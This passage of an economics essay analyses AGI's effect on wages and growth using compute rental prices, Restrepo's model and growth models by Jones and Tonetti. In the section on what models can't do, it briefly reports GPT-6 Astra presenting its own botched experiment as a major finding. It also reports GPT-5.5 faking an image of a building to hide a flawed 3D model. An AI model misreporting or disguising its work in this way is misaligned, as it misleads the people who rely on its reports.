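| 1 H100-hour (a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s) | $2.35 | $3.39 | $5.97 |
| 10 H100-hours (settling disputes) | $23.50 | $33.90 | $59.70 |
| 1,000 H100-hours (a brain at 10^18 FLOP/s) | $2,350 | $3,390 | $5,970 |

The clerk now costs 30 dollars an hour. The ceiling on her hourly pay is below 3 dollars if she can only enter invoices, and between 23.50 and 59.70 dollars if she can settle disputes. The ceiling in the bottom row would be too high to limit anyone's pay in practice.

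But these prices reflect a world in which AI can do only some kinds of work, and they would not last if AGI arrived. Suppose that one H100 could suddenly do any worker's whole job. Employers would rather rent a chip for 3 dollars an hour than hire a clerk for 30, and they would all try to rent one at once. In mid-2026 there were only about 31 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 830 million people at work at any moment, so rents would rise towards wages long before wages fell to 3 dollars. Rents already respond quickly to demand. The one-year contract price rose almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026.

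As chips became plentiful, rents would fall again, lowering the ceiling. In Restrepo's model, rents settle at *A*, the output added by one more unit of computation when chips do all the bottleneck work. No current price measures *A*. How pay changes in the meantime depends on whether chips or software are limiting automation.

The ceiling also applies to supplementary work. If an hour of a potter's work became worth more than the computation needed to replace it, someone would use chips to make pots. People keep some kinds of work because so many of them are available to do it that their pay is too low to make replacing them worthwhile. In the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Lichtenberg (2026) presents the survival of most human work as Restrepo's finding. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may survive, and his results don't establish how much.

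### The division of income

If people's pay can't exceed the value of the computation they save, the labour share can't exceed the human share of all computation. In the office example, the clerks' pay stays at 381 accounts while output grows without limit, and their share falls from 91 per cent to 1 per cent. Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, describes the end of this process. If all the clerks left an office with 400,000 H100-hours a week, output would drop by only 1 per cent.

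This limit would not have much effect for some time. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the human share of computation falls from 96 per cent in mid-2026 to 50 per cent in early 2030. Workers already receive only about half of world output, so the limit would not reduce their share before about then. For the human share to reach 1 per cent would take another five years, some 80 billion H100-equivalents and more electricity than the world now generates. If a brain performs 10^18 FLOP/s, the human share reaches 50 per cent and 1 per cent seven and a half years later. The limit also applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work. Until then, people with skills that AI lacks can earn more than the cost of the computation that would one day replace them.

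Restrepo illustrates the eventual collapse of the labour share by comparing human brains with an economy of 10^54 FLOP/s. That number is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bound on what a civilisation could compute using the resources of space. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physics would allow about 10^40 operations a year on Earth, or 3 × 10^32 a second, so reaching 10^54 would take about 3 × 10^21 Earths. Restrepo's conclusion would hold with far less computing power. Even at the highest brain speed he uses, 8 billion people would provide less than 0.003 per cent of the computation in an economy that reached the limit for Earth.

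Lichtenberg also repeats the comparison with 10^54, but gives 10^18 FLOP/s as the computing power of all human brains combined. That figure is the top of Restrepo's range for a single brain. At that speed, eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10^27 FLOP/s. If all human brains combined performed only 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand H100s would already match them.

Benzell and Fradkin doubt that a result about the infinite future is much of a guide to the next hundred years. Benzell sees an over 90 per cent chance that the labour share will fall very far within a century of AGI, for instance from 60 per cent of income to between 5 and 20 per cent. But he sees less than a 10 per cent chance that it will drop below 1 per cent, because he thinks some work will always require a person. Fradkin also thinks a share that low is unlikely so soon. Reading the paper did not change either estimate.

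### Whether workers would gain

Workers can earn more in total even as their share of income shrinks, if income grows enough. The clerks' share of the office's income falls towards zero, but their total pay rises from 200 accounts to 381. Restrepo proves that total wages in an economy with AGI are at least as high as before it, as long as labour and computation are the only scarce inputs.

His proof uses a thought experiment in which 1 per cent of all workers, with the same mix of skills as everyone else, move to a zone without AGI and produce as people did before it. With constant returns, they would make 1 per cent of what the old economy made. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers now add to it, which under competition equals their present pay. If that pay were lower than before AGI, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already arrange work so that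 no such move can raise output, so their pay must be at least as high as it was.

The guarantee covers workers as a group, so some workers can still lose. Suppose two of the ten clerks can only enter invoices. Before the office rented chips, they earned half an account per hour, like everyone else. Once chips do both kinds of work, an hour of entry saves only half an H100-hour, so the two clerks' pay drops by about 90 per cent. Total pay for all ten clerks still rises, from 200 to 309.

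Thompson and colleagues consider the gains to workers much less certain than Restrepo does. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computation, whereas today's workers already use computers and compete with them. Wages could be higher with AGI than they were before computers and still fall from today's level. The discussants also cite research by Autor and Thompson, which finds that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of people's jobs.

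Scarce resources weaken the proof further, as Restrepo acknowledges. People in the zone would need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Benzell finds the idea of a zone naive because a powerful AI might already have used up the wood people needed to get started. He adds that investors might stop paying for the tools and training that make people productive, because they would earn more by building more AI.

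An example with a fixed supply of land shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a fifth of all income goes to land and the rest to work, and that chips multiply the total amount of work a thousandfold. In the standard formula (*output = work^0.8 × land^0.2*), output and rents both rise 251-fold, but pay for an hour of work falls by three-quarters because each hour has only a thousandth as much land to go with it. The fixed supply of land would therefore do little to stop growth, but people who live on their wages would become much poorer.

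Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources still rises, and that people own these resources just as they own their labour. In the example, wages and rents together rise about 50-fold, but nearly all of that goes to landowners. Everyone owns their own labour, but many people own no land or shares in the companies that own chips. Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, says 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets.

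To spread the income from chips more widely, Restrepo suggests that governments could pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing capacity as a public resource, like land or minerals, and share out what it earns. Thompson and colleagues also think workers may need such transfers, but they fear that by then the owners of AI could have overwhelming political power. People might then not even receive the wages that Restrepo's model predicts, since it assumes that employers have to compete for workers.

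## Whether a shortage of chips explains AI's small economic effect so far

By mid-2026, AI's effect on jobs was still small. HRMorning's *AI Transformation Is Reason to Rethink How You Measure Performance* cites ADP and Stanford payroll data showing that, in July, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 0.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1 per cent higher in the least exposed. AI-related investment had a larger effect on the economy. Epoch AI cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that it contributed about 1 percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 per cent of the total. But building a data centre raises GDP even if its chips are not used for anything useful.

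Milkweed argues that the effect of using AI had to be small because there were so few chips. Even if AI could do all knowledge work, the chips of late 2024 could have added only about 1 per cent to the world's knowledge workers. By mid-2026, the chips doing inference could add between 1.6 and 24 per cent, depending on the exchange rate.

A limit like this rules out very large effects, but it explains a small one only if the economy is close to the limit. Suppose a model enters 60 of the accounts office's 6,000 invoices a week. If the office wants to send it more but can't afford the chip time, a shortage of chips explains the low number. Extra chips would make no difference if the model makes too many mistakes or nobody has connected it to the ledger yet.

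### Too few chips or too little ability

Restrepo describes two ways an economy could move towards AGI. In a compute-binding transition, AI can already do a task, but chips are too scarce to be worth using on it. In an algorithm-binding transition, there are plenty of chips, but AI can't yet do the task.

Either a shortage of chips or a lack of capable software could keep an office from using AI to settle disputed invoices. The task would be compute-binding if a model could do it but needed 10 H100-hours to replace an hour of a clerk's time. At the on-demand price of about $3.39 per H100-hour, the model would cost $33.90, so the office would keep its clerk, who costs $30 an hour, until the price fell below $3. If no model can settle a dispute at any price, the office has to wait for better software and may switch as soon as it arrives.

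| | Compute-binding | Algorithm-binding |
|---|---|---|
| Why people still do a task | Chips are worth more elsewhere | AI can't do it |
| Price of computation | Falls steadily | Can jump when AI becomes able to do new work |
| Wages | Total pay rises, and no occupation's pay jumps | Can jump up or down |
| Pace of automation | Gradual, starting with the tasks that need least computation | Sudden, whenever the software improves |

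Pay in a single occupation can still fall for a while in a compute-binding transition. While clerks and chips both enter invoices, an hour of a clerk's data entry is worth the same as the half H100-hour it saves, so the clerks' pay falls along with chip prices until they have all moved to handling disputes. In an algorithm-binding transition, people who can do something AI can't may earn a large premium, but they lose it all at once when AI can do the last task that uses their skill.

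Restrepo expects the real path could mix the two. His version of the algorithm-binding case assumes that firms adopt an application as soon as it works, so slow adoption has to be considered separately.

### What chip prices show

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, to $2.35 an hour, even though the chip first went on sale in 2022. The rise shows that the market was tight, but in Restrepo's model it suggests that scarcity was not holding AI back. If AI could already do everything and lacked only chips, the price of computation would fall steadily as companies installed more of them. A price that rises while the stock of chips is growing 2.6-fold a year suggests that AI has become able to do more, which makes each chip more valuable.

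The rise in chip rental prices has other possible causes. AI companies also rent chips to train future models, so prices partly reflect what investors expect AI to do later. A delay at a chip factory could also raise prices.

The level of the price is more informative than its direction. If AI could do all knowledge work, employers would bid the hourly rent of an H100 up towards the wages it saves. For clerks who cost $30 an hour, each H100-hour would save $60 at Milkweed's exchange rate, $150 at Epoch AI's central rate and $10 at the least favourable rate, where an hour of work takes 3 H100-hours. The rent was $2.35 on contract, and even Amazon's price for capacity booked in advance was only $5.97.

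Many of the world's clerks earn much less than $30 an hour, but scarce chips would go to the best-paid work first. At the least favourable exchange rate, all the chips equal only 16 million workers. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 30 million software engineers, so programming alone could absorb every chip. If AI could do every office job and lacked only hardware, chips would therefore have cost far more than they did.

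### Whether demand for tokens is outgrowing supply

The main evidence for a shortage is Epoch AI's May 2026 study of a possible compute crunch. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, based on the number of tokens Google processes and a separate estimate for all companies combined.

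These demand figures count tokens that companies processed, so the tenfold figure doesn't measure how many requests went unserved. Token use can grow faster than the capacity to run a fixed model only if companies switch to smaller models, run models more efficiently or make better use of their chips. Epoch AI suggests that smaller and more efficient models made the growth possible. A rapid fall in the computation needed per token would make a shortage less likely.

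Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers would need if they used AI as much as the heaviest users do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including roughly a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from the open model Kimi K2.6. About 47 per cent of programmers used AI daily in mid-2025. If all these daily users used as much as Meta's staff or Apple's engineers, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

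Whether that is too much depends on how long the requests are. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips could have produced 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000 tokens of text in each request, which is typical for coding agents. That was enough for even the highest estimate. With 128,000 tokens per request, they could have produced only 500 million a second.

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. With supply starting at 6 billion tokens a second, demand would overtake it in under five months if demand starts at 4 billion, but only after more than three years if it starts at 200 million. Epoch AI's data are therefore consistent with a shortage beginning in 2026 or not until 2029. Including older chips, which the 6 billion figure leaves out, would push both dates back.

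The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence of a shortage. Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests that chips are scarce. In November 2026, Epoch AI still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. But its prediction that tokens from large models would become more expensive had not come true by then, at least in published prices. OpenAI priced tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra 20 per cent below those from GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic also cut the price of its leading model to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens when it released Fable 5.2, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports.

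Token prices can fall while chips stay scarce, because newer chips and better software produce more tokens per dollar. Prices also don't fully reflect the scarcity when providers set quotas, since customers who reach a limit would often have paid for more. The shortage seems real for people who run long tasks with the largest models, mostly programmers. There is much less evidence that it limits the use of AI in ordinary office work.

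### What models still can't do

The most direct evidence that AI lacks the necessary ability comes from tests on real work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders held the work to the standards they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would be willing to automate a task only if a model met all of its requirements.

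An AI model that scores 65 per cent may save less than 65 per cent of the time a task takes, because it may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones, leaving someone to find and fix each mistake. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the tested models too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A manager who trusted the report would have been misled, and checking it properly means going back over the experiment.

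Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The tasks come from one small research organisation whose staff also set the standard, so the result may not apply to an accounts office. The test is also slightly biased towards failure because it leaves out a task that a model could usually do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

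The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at a quality a paying client would accept, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The 240 projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 to 16.1 per cent in under eight months.

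A few hundred projects need very little of the world's computing capacity, so a shortage of chips can't explain why agents fail most of them. The failures also don't seem to come from running out of computing time. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was still flawed. Spending more doesn't guarantee success. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on AA-Briefcase, a test of 91 knowledge-work tasks, the cost per task ranged from about 4 cents to more than 31 dollars. The most expensive model, Fable 5, was also the best, but it fully solved only 3 per cent of the tasks.

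These results are compatible with AI being useful. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) reports that AI's work on a much larger set of tasks is mostly "minimally sufficient". Such work can save time when a person checks it, but the employer still needs that person. Even much better scores would leave some doubt about whether AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such tests are well defined and largely self-contained, while a whole job also includes finding out what needs doing.

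### Tasks that AI can do but people keep

People still do some tasks that AI could do, because people are cheaper. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied this for computer vision, which recognises things in images. They compared the cost of building and running a system for each task that computer vision could take over with the wages it would save. The tasks worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only 23 per cent of the pay for all these tasks.

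One of their examples is a small bakery where checking ingredients by eye takes about 6 per cent of the bakers' time. If five bakers earn $48,000 each, a system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Such cases resemble Restrepo's compute-binding transition, because AI can do the work but costs more than it saves. But the main obstacle was the large upfront cost of building a system for one task in one business, and more chips would have removed only part of that cost.

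A single general-purpose language model can serve millions of customers, who pay for each use and no longer have to build their own systems. Later measurements suggest that running costs are now low where AI can do the work. Milkweed cites a comparison on AI research tasks in which eight hours of work cost about $123 for an AI agent and about $1,855 for a human expert. The two didn't necessarily produce equally good work. But on METR's software tasks, more than 80 per cent of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer would.

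Costs have continued to fall. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI measured this itself, but the exact size of the saving would matter little to an employer who already pays only a tenth of an engineer's wage for AI.

If chips were the main limit, companies would keep extending AI to more demanding tasks until the last ones cost about as much in computation as in wages. A 10-to-1 gap between wages and computing costs on tasks that AI can do suggests that something else is stopping them, possibly an upfront cost. For example, entering 50 invoices a week takes an office clerk five hours, which costs $7,800 a year. The chip time would cost about $1,500 a year even at $12 an hour, but a programmer could easily charge more than the $6,300 difference to connect the model to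 an old ledger program. Halving the price of chips would save the office only about $750 a year.

### Slow adoption and unfinished products

Many firms don't use AI. In July 2026, 22 per cent of American firms told the US Census Bureau they were using it, up from 18 per cent in response to the same question eight months earlier. A firm where one employee drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

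Polls of individuals suggest that most AI use is light. In March 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 American adults, according to InfoCom's *Ένας στους πέντε εργαζόμενους αναφέρει αντικατάσταση εργασιών από την AI* (2026). Half had used AI in the previous week, but 62.5 per cent of users did only one or two quick tasks with it on their busiest day, and about 6 per cent were intensive users. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* adds that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task.

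Light use could reflect what AI is unable to do, because people give a model only the parts of a task it can handle. But some of the light use does look like slow adoption by employers. About half of the people who use AI for work rely on free versions or their own subscriptions. These workers evidently find AI useful before their employers have bought it, and they usually can't connect a model to the company's ledger from a personal account.

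Among large companies, adoption has spread faster than its effect on profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The stock of chips more than doubled over roughly the same period, so if a shortage of chips had been the main obstacle, one might expect that share to have risen. This is weak evidence, though, because gains can grow at companies already reporting an effect without raising the share.

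Other steps in production can also limit how much AI raises output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much code programmers produced with how much software they released. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. AI could do the task, programmers had adopted it, and they had enough chip time to write far more code. Most of the gain was lost later, presumably while people were reviewing and testing the code or deciding what to build, so more chips for writing code would mainly have produced more unreleased code.

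### How much each explanation can carry

We can compare the explanations by imagining each obstacle removed in turn. Suppose AI companies suddenly had ten times as many chips in mid-2026 but the same models. Token prices would fall, quotas would disappear and programmers would run more agents. This could matter a good deal to the heaviest users. Some Apple engineers can spend $300 a day on tokens, about a quarter of an engineer's daily pay at the Google rate Milkweed uses ($143.61 an hour), so cheaper tokens would change how they work. But offices that don't trust a model with disputed invoices would still not trust it, and the extra code would still need review.

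If models could do all knowledge work as reliably as people and every firm adopted them at once, AI's contribution could grow about fourfold before the existing chips ran out. At Milkweed's exchange rate, the chips doing inference could match about 97 million full-time workers, while actual use equalled at most about 23 million. These estimates can't settle the question alone, because the lowest estimate of capacity, 16 million workers, is below the estimate of use. The price of chips is better evidence, and it suggests that AI's effect is small mainly because models lack the necessary ability. Slow adoption and downstream limits explain much of the rest, especially in programming, where AI is most able.

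Milkweed's argument is stronger for 2024, when there were far fewer chips. It also explains why no improvement in software alone could have transformed the economy by 2026.

A shortage of chips may also partly explain the missing ability. AI companies use about half of their computing power, and sometimes more, for research and training, so with more chips they might have built better models sooner. Restrepo leaves out this link by treating better software and more chips as separate kinds of progress. How much the link matters depends on whether researchers are short of chips or ideas, which can't be determined from rental prices.

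If models improve quickly, chips could soon become the main limit on AI's economic effect. H100 rental prices well above $10 an hour, without a disruption in supply, would be a sign that this had begun.

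## Work that more computation does not speed up

Machines overtook people at arithmetic long ago, and economic growth did not explode. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, measured the speed and cost of calculation from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. His baseline is a person working by hand, who takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. In 1900, machines in the United States could do about a thousandth of the arithmetic that the entire workforce could have done by hand. By the middle of the century they could do about as much as the workforce, and by 2005 about a trillion times as much.

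If arithmetic could replace all other work, output would have risen about a trillionfold in those last 55 years. Instead, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*, productivity growth in the United States and other rich countries slowed considerably after about 1973 and stayed slow for about two decades.

Nordhaus thinks the value of an extra calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost. For example, adding up a ledger again is worth nothing once it balances. Computers, software and office machines together also made up only 0.1 per cent of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. Computing improved by about 45 per cent a year after 1945. If capital earns a third of all income, this improvement adds about 0.015 percentage points to annual growth at the 1945 share and 0.35 points at the 2000 share.

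The Burroughs company reported that in a 1909 test, a clerk with its adding machine could list and add in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. But the machine did not speed up other work, such as opening the post or querying a wrong bill, so the office as a whole did not get six times as much done.

AI may, like earlier computers, speed up only part of a job. Jones (2026), a growth economist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Another view is that arithmetic was one narrow task, while AI may eventually do every task. Jones takes this view seriously too, and asks what would happen if AI did every cognitive task, and AI with advanced robots did every physical task, more cheaply than people.

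### When one task becomes free

Suppose the accounts office's output depends equally on entering invoices (*E*), which a computer can do, and counting the boxes that arrive (*C*), which it can't. Economists often write this as

*output = (½E^r + ½C^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ*

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and the formula simplifies to *output = 2/(1/E + 1/C)*. Both tasks start at 1, and the amount of counting never changes.

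| Invoice entry | Output if σ = 0.5 | Entry's share of income | Output if σ = 2 | Entry's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 4.33 | 76% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 30.25 | 91% |
| Infinite | 2 | 0% | Infinite | 100% |

The numbers for σ = 0.5 are the same as for a clerk who spends 30 minutes entering each delivery and 30 minutes counting it. Making entry ten times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 33, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it to 30.3. Even if entry took no time, counting would still take 30 minutes per delivery, so output could at most double.

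If the elasticity of substitution is 2, extra entry can replace missing counts, so output can grow without limit as entry increases. For example, the office might compare every invoice with years of past orders and stop counting deliveries from suppliers who are never wrong.

The income columns may help show which case applies, because when σ is below 1, a task that becomes abundant earns a shrinking share of income. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American private-business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, although computing power grew enormously. This fits an elasticity below 1, but it reflects what people used older computers for. A machine that can do many more tasks could reverse the trend.

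Jones and Tonetti also work out how much output would rise if some tasks became free and nothing else changed. If those tasks now receive a share *s* of income,

*output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))*

With *s* at one half and σ at 0.5, this gives the doubling in the table. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent at the same elasticity. They assume cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn. Unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by about 19 per cent at their preferred value of 0.3. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

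This formula assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent instead of 19, which is still small for an economy with unlimited thinking at no cost.

The preferred value of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly give figures between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. All the estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work.

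### How machines raised productivity in the past

Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and both can improve at it over time. A firm switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and people hardly do.

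They break down productivity growth, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting growth in labour and capital, as follows:

*productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)*

The baseline covers people's improvement at each task and everything else that makes the economy more productive. For American private business since 1950, the baseline is −0.1 per cent a year, capital's share is 0.35, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that gap by capital's share and adding the baseline gives the actual growth rate of about 1.2 per cent a year. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

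The baseline can be negative even though output per worker rose substantially, because people were also doing fewer kinds of task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 per cent of people's remaining tasks each year. This left more workers for each remaining task, which at σ = 0.3 is enough to explain all of the rise in output per worker. They guess that a graduate today is not much better at inverting matrices without a computer than a graduate in 1950 was.

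The weakest part of the method is the estimate of how many tasks machines took over. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The gap was 5 points or more in Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version and at least 3 in the March version.

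They also calculated that private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had improved just as fast but never taken on a new task. This helps to explain Nordhaus's result. Further falls in the price of arithmetic soon mattered little, and computers contributed to growth mainly when people found new tasks for them.

### Two paths for future growth

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They run this model at two speeds. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. (The January version said 19 per cent. It is also the source of the 4 per cent gain by 2040 that Coey (2026) cites in *Why Economists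 and AI optimists talk past each other*.)

If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This projection starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, twice the historical trend, so it exceeded the real economy's growth from the start.

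In the slower case, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3 per cent of them. Growth figures from the next few decades therefore couldn't show whether full automation is possible.

The two cases differ so much because they are on opposite sides of a threshold. Growth explodes in the model if each round of automation leads to a larger one. By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, this happens when machines take over more than about 1.75 per cent of people's remaining tasks a year. The historical rate of 1.7 per cent is just below that, and the computer industry's rate of about 4 per cent is well above it. Crossing the threshold doesn't make growth fast straight away, because even at 4 per cent a year, people's remaining tasks take 17 years to halve.

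Both paths base their speed on past automation, not on what AI can do or how many chips there are. Critics think AI will automate work faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, reports a fast scenario in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously each side takes the tasks that hold back the rest.

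### Thinking still needs something to act

For Jones and Tonetti, the limit is the work that people still do. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) places the limit elsewhere. It argues that all production needs physical action and instructions for that action. It calls the physical side hardware, which includes human muscle, machines and computer chips, and the instructions software, which includes human thought, programs and AI models.

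In the accounts office, deciding which delivery to check counts as software, and walking to the warehouse counts as hardware. A person or a robot can do the walking, and a person or an AI model can do the deciding, so people and machines are substitutes within each category. But more deciding cannot replace the physical work of counting the boxes, so hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1.

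On this view, the share of computation done by chips measures only how much of the economy's software they supply. Even if chips did all the economy's computation, output would still depend on its trucks, machine tools and robots. AI chips themselves count as hardware because they are physical equipment that uses energy, so a data centre competes with a robot factory for investment.

Growiec and colleagues estimate that American software grew systematically faster than hardware from 1968 to 2019. If that continues, physical action will increasingly be the scarce input. They still expect full automation and growth about ten times as fast as today's. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so once AI can replace human thought, the supply of software can grow as fast as the chips that run it. Factories can then build more chips, robots and other machines without needing more people. The researchers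 assume that energy and raw materials never run short, which matters a great deal if growth depends on building things.

### If physical work takes far more computation

Even with enough robots, controlling them may take a lot of computation. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often very hard for machines, while mathematics is comparatively easy for them. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds this to Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI by dividing work into cognitive and physical tasks. (Restrepo already lets the exchange rate differ between tasks, so the real change is to let it be infinite for some essential physical work.)

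Bara's example gives cognitive and physical work equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 FLOP, and an hour of physical work takes 10^21. Chips can do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Workers receive about half of all income between those dates and almost nothing afterwards.

These dates aren't reliable. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI computing capacity as about 10^22 FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example uses 10^22 as the total for a whole year. It also assumes that capacity grows 22 per cent a year, when it has recently grown by about 150 per cent, and that there are only 10^9 hours of work a year, enough for 500,000 full-time workers. Correcting these one after another moves the date for physical work a long way:

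| Assumptions | Years until chips could do all the physical work |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| Capacity of 10^22 operations a second | 6 |
| Also 3.5 billion workers | 50 |
| Also capacity growing 2.5-fold a year | 11 |

The rate for cognitive work is also doubtful. An H100 performs 10^14 operations in a tenth of a second, while Milkweed estimated that an H100 needs half an hour to replace an hour of expert work. If all the world's work had been cognitive, the chips of 2025 could have done it hundreds of times over at Bara's rate.

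With the corrected numbers, a shortage of computation would protect physical work for about a decade. It could last much longer for other reasons, such as a shortage of robots or of software that can control them. If some essential physical task always needs a person, the labour share in Bara's model stays at one half permanently. The one half is simply the weight Bara chose for physical work, and it stays constant only because the elasticity is exactly 1. Other elasticities lead to very different outcomes as chips multiply:

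| Elasticity between human-only work and the rest | Output in the long run | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Reaches a ceiling that rises only as people improve | Rises towards 100% |
| Exactly 1 | Grows, but more slowly than chips | Stays constant |
| Above 1 | Grows almost as fast as chips | Falls towards zero |

In Bara's version, human-only work protects workers' share of income but does little to slow growth. Output rises with the square root of the number of chips, so if chips multiplied 2.5-fold a year, output would still grow by 58 per cent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output in the same economy could at most double, however many chips were added.

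### Work that customers want people to do

Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Some work, such as rewiring an old house, is hard for robots, but better machines could eventually do it, and few owners would object if they did it well. Other work is valued because a person does it. Sport would stay human however good robots became, because spectators pay to watch people. Both reasons probably apply to nursing and teaching small children.

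If people kept 5 per cent of tasks and everything else became free, output would rise 3.6-fold in Jones and Tonetti's formula at σ = 0.3, and 20-fold at σ = 0.5. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. Nearly all income would go to workers, an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease. A kindergarten teacher looks after about as many children as she did decades ago, but her school has to raise her pay to keep her from leaving for jobs where higher productivity has raised wages. As other things get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on services like hers.

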